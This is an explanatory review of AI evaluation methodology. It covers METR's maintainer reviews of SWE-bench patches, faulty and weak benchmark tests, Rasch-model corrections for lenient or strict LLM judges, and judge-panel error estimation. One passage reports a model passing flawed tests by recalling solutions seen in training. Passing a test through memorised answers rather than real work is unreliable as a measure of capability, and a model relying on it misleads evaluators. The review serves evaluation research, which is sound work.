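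In March 2026, METR published reviews by four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. By METR's counts for each model, 265 of these patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 only for a side check, and counted every failed patch as a rejection in the main results.

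The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They couldn't see their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review a little easier on the AI patches.

To see how consistent such reviews are, METR mixed in 47 "golden" patches, the human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average golden patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably about minor problems.

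### Dividing by the human baseline

METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. After this division, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the division.

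This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with specificity set to 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. The formula then reduces to the merge rate divided by the sensitivity, which is 0.68 as measured on the golden patches.

The 68% is based on only 47 golden patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty. Including it would raise the standard error of the gap from 2.7 to roughly 4.3 points, but the gap would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

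Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. They may have recognised some golden patches, which are part of their projects' history, and accepted them more readily. In that case, 68% is too high for the AI patches, and METR's scores are too low. But if the maintainers were right to reject some of the golden patches, their sensitivity is above 68%, and METR's scores are too high.

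The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the agents' pytest patches were worse than their test results suggest or the reviewer was unusually strict. A separate baseline for each project could help, but 47 golden patches are too few to split among three projects.

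Test errors would account for only part of the gap, even if it were measured perfectly. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, but they rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore claims that people who read a 60% test score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agents are, not that the models can't write mergeable patches.

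The difference looks even larger in terms of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rougher than the pass rates because most SWE-bench problems take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extrapolate.

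The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Are LLMs not getting better*, goes further and argues that merge rates did not improve during 2025. It fits a constant and a rising line to four of METR's five merge rates, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each rate has been predicted once. The constant predicted better, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129 for the line. Commenters objected that not all five were flagship models and that the newest came out before a clear jump in quality. Five merge rates also seem too few to support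 either a growing gap or a lack of improvement, because one weak model can change the slope considerably.

### Bad patches that maintainers accept

METR's division treats maintainers as if they never accept a bad patch. Suppose instead that they accept one in ten, so their specificity is 0.9. A merge rate of 34% then gives:

(0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.58 = 41%

The corrected score is 41% instead of 50%, because some of the accepted patches were bad.

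This example assumes that maintainers review every patch. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, so they had fewer bad patches to accept by mistake. They accepted about 39% of the passing patches. With a specificity of 0.9, the correction raises this to 51%, or about 29% of all patches. METR's division gives 33% of all patches. The gap between tests and maintainers would therefore grow from 24 to about 28 percentage points.

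Nobody knows the maintainers' real specificity, because METR didn't give them any patches that it knew to be bad. Maintainers elsewhere do accept some bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) reran 30 merged AI-written fixes that were meant to make programs more efficient, and nine of them brought no significant gain or made performance worse. This doesn't mean that the specificity is 70%, because nine in 30 is the share of accepted fixes that were bad, and the formula needs the share of bad fixes that maintainers accept. Some of the projects in the study also merge nearly everything that agents submit, often without a second person reviewing it.

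METR could measure specificity by adding patches with known faults to the set that maintainers review. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) already generates plausible but incorrect patches for SWE-bench problems to find out what the tests miss. If maintainers reviewed 47 of these and accepted about 10%, the standard error of that rate would be 4.4 percentage points, which is imprecise but better than assuming they accept none. The faults would have to be about as hard to spot as those in the agents' own patches.

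### Were the failed patches really bad?

METR also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But the patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

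A month earlier, an audit had found many more faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. A correct patch that uses any other name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for something that the description doesn't specify. One original patch fixed three bugs, but the description given to the agent covers only one of them, and the tests check for all three. The other flawed problems, 5.1% of those audited,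 had different faults.

The two results are compatible, partly because they count different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests can reject good work, and METR counted problems whose tests did reject it. If an agent submits a bad patch to a problem with bad tests, the failing grade is still correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, refuse to pool error rates from different studies for a similar reason.

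OpenAI also chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. A test that rejects good work makes even a strong model fail, so this selection greatly increases the share of faulty tests among the audited problems. The 82 faulty problems are only 16.4% of the full benchmark. This is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, though o3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least some solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

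Faulty tests matter more as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model in METR's study, failed about 68% of the problems. If 16.4% of the problems were faulty and the model failed all of those, they would account for about a quarter of its failures. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%. For a model with that score, the same faulty problems could account for 86% of the failures. METR's assumption is therefore much safer for the models METR tested than it would be for newer ones.

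Faulty tests could account for much of METR's gap, but probably not all of it. If 16.4% of METR's problems were faulty too, and every model always wrote mergeable patches for them that failed the tests, the average normalised merge rate would rise from 33% to about 50%, still below the 58% that passed the tests.

Tests can also be too weak. Yu and colleagues added stricter tests to half of the 500 problems, and about one in five patches that had passed the original tests now failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of this drop may come from new tests that reject valid patches, a risk Wu and colleagues point out. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, so a test that follows that code too closely can easily reject a correct patch.

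Scores can also be too high because models saw the problems and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Training on such details lets a model pass faulty tests that would otherwise lower its score, so the two errors partly cancel out.

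The table shows the direction of each error. The last column refers to METR's gap, the test score minus the normalised merge rate.

| Source of error | Test score | Normalised merge rate | METR's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject good patches | Too low | Too low, as maintainers never see them | Too large |
| Tests pass bad patches | Too high | Little effect, as maintainers review them | Reflects a real error in the tests |
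| Maintainers accept bad patches | No effect | Too high | Too small |
| Maintainers favour golden patches over equally good AI ones | No effect | Too low | Too large |
| Models saw the solutions in training | Too high | Probably too high | Unclear |

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Human engineers counted 249 broken tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. The engineers named tests that miss incomplete solutions as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

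### Control answers at both ends of a scale

The golden patches gave METR anchors only for good work. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses anchors for both good and bad work. The GPBam benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state law examination. An AI model reads the facts of a case and writes a full legal opinion. Three LLM judges compare the opinion's correctness, completeness, reasoning, structure and citations with those of a reference solution from the course. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the median is the final score.

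The judges also grade three control answers for every case. The reference solution scored 100 on all 81 cases. The reference solution to a different case, which is expert legal writing that answers the wrong question, scored 0, and so did an answer that only restates the facts. So the judges do not give credit for legal style alone, and an answer can reach the top of the scale.

But these controls are easy to grade. The judges are given the reference solution, so they only need to recognise that an answer is identical to it or unrelated. Zubaer and colleagues point out that grading them requires no legal judgement and doesn't show that the scale is linear between its ends.

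Two anchors are enough to fix a straight line, but a curve can pass through the same two points and differ from the line everywhere else. Suppose a generous judge's score is 100 × √(quality / 100) and a strict judge's is 100 × (quality / 100)². Both give 0 to worthless work and 100 to perfect work, but work that deserves 50 gets 71 from the generous judge and 25 from the strict one.

GPBam's judges show the problem. Each scored the controls close to 0 and 100, but their average scores for Claude Opus 5's opinions were 70, 74 and 90. They ranked the 32 tested models in nearly the same order, so the ranking may be sound. The gaps between models are less certain. Claude Opus 5 led the runner-up, Gemini 3.7 Flash, by 8 points with one judge and 13 with another, and all 32 models averaged between 5 and 76, where there are no anchors.

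As a further check, Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 of the opinions. It agreed with the panel on the weakest ones but was increasingly strict on the better ones. For every 10-point rise in the panel's score, Claude's rose by only 5.6 on average. Noise in the panel's scores may have lowered that figure. But Claude's written comments suggest that the panel was too forgiving of invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. GPBam has no human grades to show whether Claude or the panel is more accurate.

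Anchors of intermediate quality would help. The researchers could delete sections from a reference solution, reverse one of its conclusions or insert an invented provision, and a good judge should lower the score each time. Examiners would have to decide how many points to deduct for each fault, and they also disagree. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many examiners marked the same law-exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, so each anchor would need grades from several examiners.

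## Essays and summaries: estimating how severe each rater is

Examination boards rarely have enough examiners for everyone to mark every paper, so a candidate's mark depends partly on who marked it. Specialists in educational testing use a statistical model that estimates how strict each rater is and adjusts the scores accordingly. Researchers now apply it to people who grade AI output and to LLM judges. The model works without error-free grades, but it can only estimate how strict raters are compared with one another.

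### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. It extends a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch had devised for test questions. The facets are the things that influence a score, usually the work, the rater and the criterion. For any two neighbouring scores on the scale, the model assumes that:

log(probability of higher score / probability of lower score) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

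Stricter raters have higher severity, and criteria that are harder to do well on have higher difficulty. Each step from one score to the next has its own threshold, since moving from 3 to 4 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3. All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

With pass-or-fail grades there is only one step. If difficulty and threshold are both 0, the equation becomes:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − severity))

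Suppose an essay has a quality of 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 passes it with probability 0.82, and a strict rater with a severity of +0.5 passes it with probability 0.62, a gap of 20 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the essay's quality. If the quality were 3, the probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.92, a gap of only 5 points, because almost any rater passes work that good.

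On a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds of −1 and +1, the first essay's expected score is 1.57 from the lenient rater and 1.21 from the strict one. Some versions of the model give each rater a separate set of thresholds, which can reveal centrality, the habit of avoiding the top and bottom of the scale. A rater with this habit has thresholds that are far apart.

### Estimating severity from shared essays

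To compare two raters, we need essays that both have graded. Call the lenient rater A and the strict rater B. If their chance errors are independent, the model gives this ratio for any essay:

P(A passes, B fails) / P(A fails, B passes) = e^(quality − severity of A) / e^(quality − severity of B) = e^(severity of B − severity of A)

The essay's quality cancels out, so we can pool disagreements across essays without knowing which essays are good. If rater A has a severity of −0.5 and rater B has +0.5, then when they disagree, A is e (about 2.7) times as likely as B to be the one who passes the essay. A therefore passes the essay in about 73 of every 100 disagreements. An evaluator who observes 73 and 27 can estimate the difference in severity as log(73/27), or 0.99 logits, with a 95% margin of error of 0.44.

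Rater severities can also be used to adjust scores. Suppose A passes 70% of one AI system's answers and B passes 60% of another's, and answers from the same system are equally good. The log-odds of a pass are 0.85 for the first system and 0.41 for the second. Adding each rater's severity gives qualities of 0.35 and 0.91. A rater with a severity of 0 would pass 59% of the first system's answers and 71% of the second's, so the second system is better despite its lower pass rate.

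Raters do not all have to grade the same work. If C shares essays with B but not with A, the difference in severity between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. This estimate is less certain. With 100 disagreements between A and B and another 100 between B and C, the margin of error would grow from 0.44 to about 0.62 logits. But if one group of raters shares no work with another, directly or through a chain, the model can't distinguish a stricter second group from one that had worse essays to grade. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) therefore recommends planning the overlap between raters and collecting several ratings of each output, for example three to five.

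### Why only relative severity is identified

As the first section explained, scores alone cannot fix the overall level of quality, and the Rasch model does not change that. If we add a constant c to every quality and every severity, the constant cancels:

(quality + c) − (severity + c) = quality − severity

Every predicted probability stays the same, so no amount of data can determine c.

Software usually sets the raters' average severity to zero, which amounts to assuming that the average rater is fair. The alternative is to anchor one rater or one piece of work at a known value, as with the control answers in the previous section.

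In the essay-scoring audit from the first section, where scores run from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli measured each judge's severity relative to the human scores. Measuring it relative to the average judge instead did not change the order of the judges or the 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest. But the finding that 11 of the 12 judges were too strict depends on the human scores, and it holds only by the standard of the websites that graded these practice essays.

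### Correcting people's ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

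Agreement between raters was modest, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the criterion. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale, so a project manager would want to check that rater first.

T5 had the highest raw average score of the language models. After the adjustment for rater severity, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because severe raters had graded one of the two OpenAI models.

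It is surprising that correcting for severity changed the order of the models so much. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately to each source of summaries, because they could not estimate a version that included every source. Each fit has its own arbitrary constant, so qualities from different fits are comparable only if something sets those constants to the same value, and the paper doesn't describe anything that does. They call their results a proof of concept, and the ranking in particular seems too unreliable to use.

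### LLM judges of school essays

LLM judges allow better linking designs because each one can grade everything. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge scored every Brazilian essay, and the study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. With no missing scores, a simple average for each judge gives the same order of severity as the Rasch model. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data.

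The choice of judge accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 56.7% for real differences between essays on the same topic and 7.8% for rerunning the same judge. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale. The 11 LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task. Eleven raters will naturally spread further than two, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the humans. All 11 judges were stricter than the humans on every task, but *Judging the Judges*, another Rasch analysis of school writing, found that its LLM rater matched the human expert's overall severity.

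Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting Nova Lite's average bias, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the decisions therefore still differed from the human ones.

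A judge's severity also depends on the grading task. Llama 3.3 70B was the one lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, but on the English ones it was stricter than the human raters by 19% of the scale on average. The two collections differ in language, rubric, type of essay and human raters, so it is hard to say which caused the change. The rubric alone can have a large effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays, some judges' severity changed by almost 0.8 of a standard deviation of the human scores. Even rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably, though rewording the Portuguese one did not.

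### What happens when the model is updated

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. A positive number means that the newer model gave higher scores.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
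| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. During the study, the company hosting Sonnet 4 withdrew it from accounts like Sunkavalli's, so it never graded the English essays.

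Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement, and so be hard to notice. But severity is easier to monitor. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, would take about 100 essays. This check needs no human grades, though someone still has to compare the new version with human scores to find out which version is closer to them.

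### Halo

A rater who likes an essay overall may give it high marks for grammar, structure and argument without judging each one separately. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated marks alone don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each mark, subtracted the prediction from the actual mark, and calculated how strongly these differences correlated across criteria.

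When Sunkavalli had LLM judges grade the same two sets of English essays as trained human raters, on the same criteria, the judges showed less halo by this correlation. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The earlier, planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with averages of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the humans, but the judges had graded Brazilian essays and the humans had graded the English ones.

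The measured halo in the same human marks rose from between 0 and 0.26 in the first analysis to between 0.36 and 0.59 in the second, which fitted the humans and the judges together. A likely explanation is that with only two raters, the model counts much of each rater's general impression as the essay's quality. Once 11 judges are added, the estimated quality mostly reflects the judges, so a human impression that differs from theirs is counted as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking the judges to score each criterion in a separate call roughly halved their halo, from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap models.

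### Cases that people and LLMs find hard

The gaps between actual scores and a Rasch model's predictions can also show which pieces of work raters struggle to score. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,600 summaries of news articles from SummEval, a public collection in which three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary on four criteria. They had 17 small open LLMs score the same summaries on the same criteria, then fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the LLM scores.

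For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions. They call this average residual hardness. If the model predicts scores of 4, 4 and 3 from three raters, and they give 5, 2 and 3, the differences are 1, 2 and 0, and the residual hardness is 1. A high value means that raters were erratic on that item even after allowing for their severity.

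The estimated quality of the summaries had a correlation of 0.37 between people and LLMs, while residual hardness had a correlation of 0.15. Using only the experts and the seven larger LLMs raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but for hardness it was 0.09. So the larger LLMs ranked the summaries much as the experts did, but the two groups found different summaries hard to grade.

The gap was widest for consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary's claims. Cong and colleagues counted an item as hard if its value was above the group's median. 75% of the consistency items were hard for the LLMs and 51% for people. The pattern reversed for coherence, where 35% were hard for the LLMs and 57% for people. Small models may struggle with the careful comparison needed to check claims against a source, while people may differ more in what they regard as well-organised writing.

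An evaluator could use this to send human graders the items that are likely to be hard for LLMs but not for people. Cong and colleagues tried to predict these items from features such as length and the number of digits in the text. Their predictor was too weak to rely on, ranking a true case above another item 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest LLM in the study had only 14 billion parameters, so different items may be hard for frontier models. Residual hardness also wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the judges make, because the fitted model would count it as part of the summary's quality or the criterion's difficulty.

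### When severity depends on the question

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested whether one severity per rater, as assumed so far, is enough for LLMs that rate hate speech. They used the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which has 50,070 online comments rated by 11,143 people. Its questionnaire has ten questions. Nine range from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide, and the tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech.

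Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated the severity of nine LLMs on 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings. A severe rater in this study needs strong evidence before calling a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they needed less evidence to call a comment hateful. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

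A single number turned out to hide a consistent pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of LLM and question:

log-odds = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold − interaction

Here "quality" is the comment's hatefulness, and the interaction is the LLM's extra severity on that question. Of the 90 interactions, 30 were statistically significant. Every LLM was less severe than expected on the direct question about hate speech, and most were more severe than expected on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The LLMs seemed to apply the general label broadly but interpret the more extreme questions literally. If an evaluator corrected for only one overall severity per LLM, the corrected answers would still label too many comments as hate speech and miss too many calls for violence.

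Severity also varied with the group a comment was about. On 5,990 comments, all nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the weaker models significantly more severe, which here means less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. For one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half.

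### Should the model fit the raters or the raters fit the model?

Specialists disagree about what to do when a rater does not follow the model. In the Rasch tradition, to which Sachdeva and Boudol belong, data must fit the model before they count as a measurement. Rasch specialists treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept itself, and they think changing the model would only hide it. Instead, they reword a question, merge answer options or retrain a rater. Sachdeva and Boudol estimate interactions, but use them to find faults in the questionnaire.

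Raters can pass this test without agreeing with each other, but each must interpret the questions consistently, so that one number can summarise how strict they are. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a strict and a lenient rater should give the same comment different ratings.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, take the other side. The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which they consider unrealistic, so they let raters differ in more ways. One addition is a discrimination parameter, which is high for raters whose scores respond strongly to quality:

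log-odds = discrimination × (quality − severity − other terms)

Their model also gives each rater a separate severity for each criterion and for each person being assessed. It can account for fatigue over a long session and for the influence of the person assessed just before.

When raters differ in discrimination, it is harder to tell which one is stricter. Suppose two raters both have a severity of 0, but one has a discrimination of 1 and the other 0.5. The first passes a good essay (quality 2) 88% of the time and the second 73%, so the first looks lenient. For a bad essay (quality −2), the figures are 12% and 27%, so the first looks strict. Quality no longer cancels out of their disagreements, so which rater seems stricter depends on the essays they both graded. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* lists this kind of cancellation, which statisticians call specific objectivity,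 among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status.

The better argument for the Rasch side is that a flexible model can fit a rater who is measuring the wrong thing. If a judge rewards length, a model with enough terms will describe its scores accurately, but the scores will still reflect length. On the other hand, some raters are more consistent than others, and a model that ignores this gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. It makes sense to treat a poor fit as a fault and look for its cause when an evaluator can still change the judge's prompt or the rubric. If the ratings have already been collected and can't be redone, a more flexible model may be the only way to use them. Such a model also needs more data, and Mignemi and colleagues warn that a panel of about five raters is too small to learn much about raters in general.

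Sunkavalli's judges fit the Rasch model poorly because their scores were too predictable, which can be mistaken for good fit. Infit, a common fit statistic, is about 1 when scores vary around the model's predictions as much as they should. For these judges it ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Each judge gave its five marks in a single reply, and the marks were closely related, but the model treats them as independent. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch estimates only as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against simple averages.

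### Skewed Score: grading the grader and the model together

Many evaluators want to compare AI models and check their grader at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a framework for this. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a single regression in which each score depends on who graded the answer and which model wrote it:

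latent score = average + grader effect + model effect

The regression also estimates cutpoints, which divide the continuous scale of latent scores into the grades 1 to 10. The probability of a grade above a given cutpoint is 1 / (1 + e^−(latent score − cutpoint)), so the model is closely related to the Rasch model, with the sign reversed so that a positive grader effect means leniency. If an answer's latent score is 1 before the grader effect and the cutpoint is 0, a human with an effect of +0.5 will grade it above the cutpoint 82% of the time and an autograder with an effect of −0.5 will do so 62% of the time, the same probabilities as in the essay example.

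The two grader effects must add up to zero, and so must the two model effects. The grader effects are therefore relative here too, with zero halfway between the human and the autograder. To treat the human as correct, the evaluator subtracts the human's effect from both grader effects.

The regression is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each effect, and uses the scores to update it to a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given the data. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional researcher called Florence, who grades 100 answers by hand and has an autograder grade the same answers. Half come from model A and half from model B. One analysis shows that the autograder is stricter than Florence and that model A is better. The scores are simulated, so the example isn't evidence of how real autograders behave.

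With several graders, a hierarchical version estimates the average severity of humans, the average severity of autograders, and how far each grader departs from their group's average. The fewer scores a grader has, the more the model pulls their estimate toward the group average. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it can understate how unusual a rarely used grader is.

The framework can also separate bias from noise in a measure of agreement. In Florence's data, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, meaning that the graders agree less than chance would predict. Dubois and colleagues use the fitted regression to simulate the scores the graders would have given if they were all equally strict. Alpha is substantially higher for these simulated scores, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity, which an evaluator can correct. The same approach would not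 have worked for the Thai bar examination, because the strict examiner's severity varied too much between answers.

### Graders that favour certain models

An LLM judge may give higher scores to answers from its own model family. To test for this, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and model, much as Sachdeva and Boudol did for questions. In the simulated example, autograder A scores model A more leniently than autograder B does.

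But these terms bring back the problem of the arbitrary constant, now separately for each model. If we raise a model's true quality by 5 points and make every grader 5 points harsher towards that model, the scores do not change. Take two judges with these average scores:

| | Answers by model A | Answers by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 70 |
| Judge B | 70 | 80 |

Both models may deserve 75, with each judge scoring its own model 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low. Or judge A may be fair and model A 10 points better, in which case all the bias is judge B's. The reverse is equally possible. The scores show that the judges treat the models differently, but not which judge is biased or which model is better.

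A Bayesian regression will still return an answer. Dubois and colleagues give every effect a prior centred on zero, so the estimates tend towards the explanation with the smallest biases, in this case the first one. That result comes from the prior, and grading more answers with the same two judges would not test it. Human grades would help, but in this framework the human grader also gets a separate term for each model. To settle the question with human grades, an evaluator has to fix those terms at zero, which means assuming that people favour neither model.

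## Panels of judges: estimating error rates with no reference grades

The Rasch model estimates how severe graders are relative to one another, but not how severe they are overall. For pass-or-fail verdicts from at least three judges, some methods can estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the share of work that is truly acceptable, without reference grades.

Pass-or-fail grading avoids the problem in the first section, where adding the same amount to every answer's quality and subtracting it from every grader's offset left all the scores unchanged. An answer is either acceptable or not, so there is no quality scale to shift. But the methods also rely on an assumption that LLM judges rarely satisfy, conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is acceptable, one judge's mistake doesn't help us predict another's.

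### What the pattern of verdicts contains

Suppose three judges grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are acceptable. Judge 1 is the judge from earlier sections, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Judge 2 has 0.8 and 0.7, and judge 3 has 0.8 and 0.6. If their errors are conditionally independent, we should expect these verdicts:

| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Answers | Share truly acceptable |
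|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 360 | 96% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 108 | 80% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 120 | 72% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 72 | 30% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 72 | 53% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 60 | 16% |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 88 | 11% |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 120 | 2% |

The evaluator sees everything except the last column. A majority vote would pass 660 answers, which is 60 too many. Treating the best judge as the reference for the others doesn't work either. Judge 2 passes 468 of the 660 answers that judge 1 passes, so its sensitivity appears to be 71% when it is actually 80%. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) shows that, in general, an imperfect reference can make a useful test look worse than it is, but never better, when their errors are conditionally independent. If the test and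 the reference share errors, the test can look better.

The table contains enough information to find the error rates. The eight counts must add up to 1,000, so seven of them are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns: the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two judges would give only three free counts for five unknowns.

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two medical tests. They applied both tests to two groups of patients in which the disease was not equally common. Each group gives three numbers, and the second group adds only one unknown, its own disease rate, so there are six numbers and six unknowns. The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups. The judge on the Remote Labor Index would have badly violated this condition if the two groups had been the answers of an older and a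 newer AI model.

There is always a mirror-image solution in which "acceptable" and "unacceptable" change places and every judge is usually wrong. The evaluator rules it out by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979 for doctors who had assessed the same patients. It works for any number of graders. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the steps are:

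1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being acceptable, such as the share of judges that passed it.
2. Average these probabilities to estimate the true rate. For each judge, add up the probabilities of the answers it passed and divide by the total for all answers, which gives its sensitivity. Do the same with the probabilities of being unacceptable and the answers it failed, which gives its specificity.
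3. Use these rates to recalculate each answer's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

probability acceptable = θ × G / [θ × G + (1 − θ) × B]

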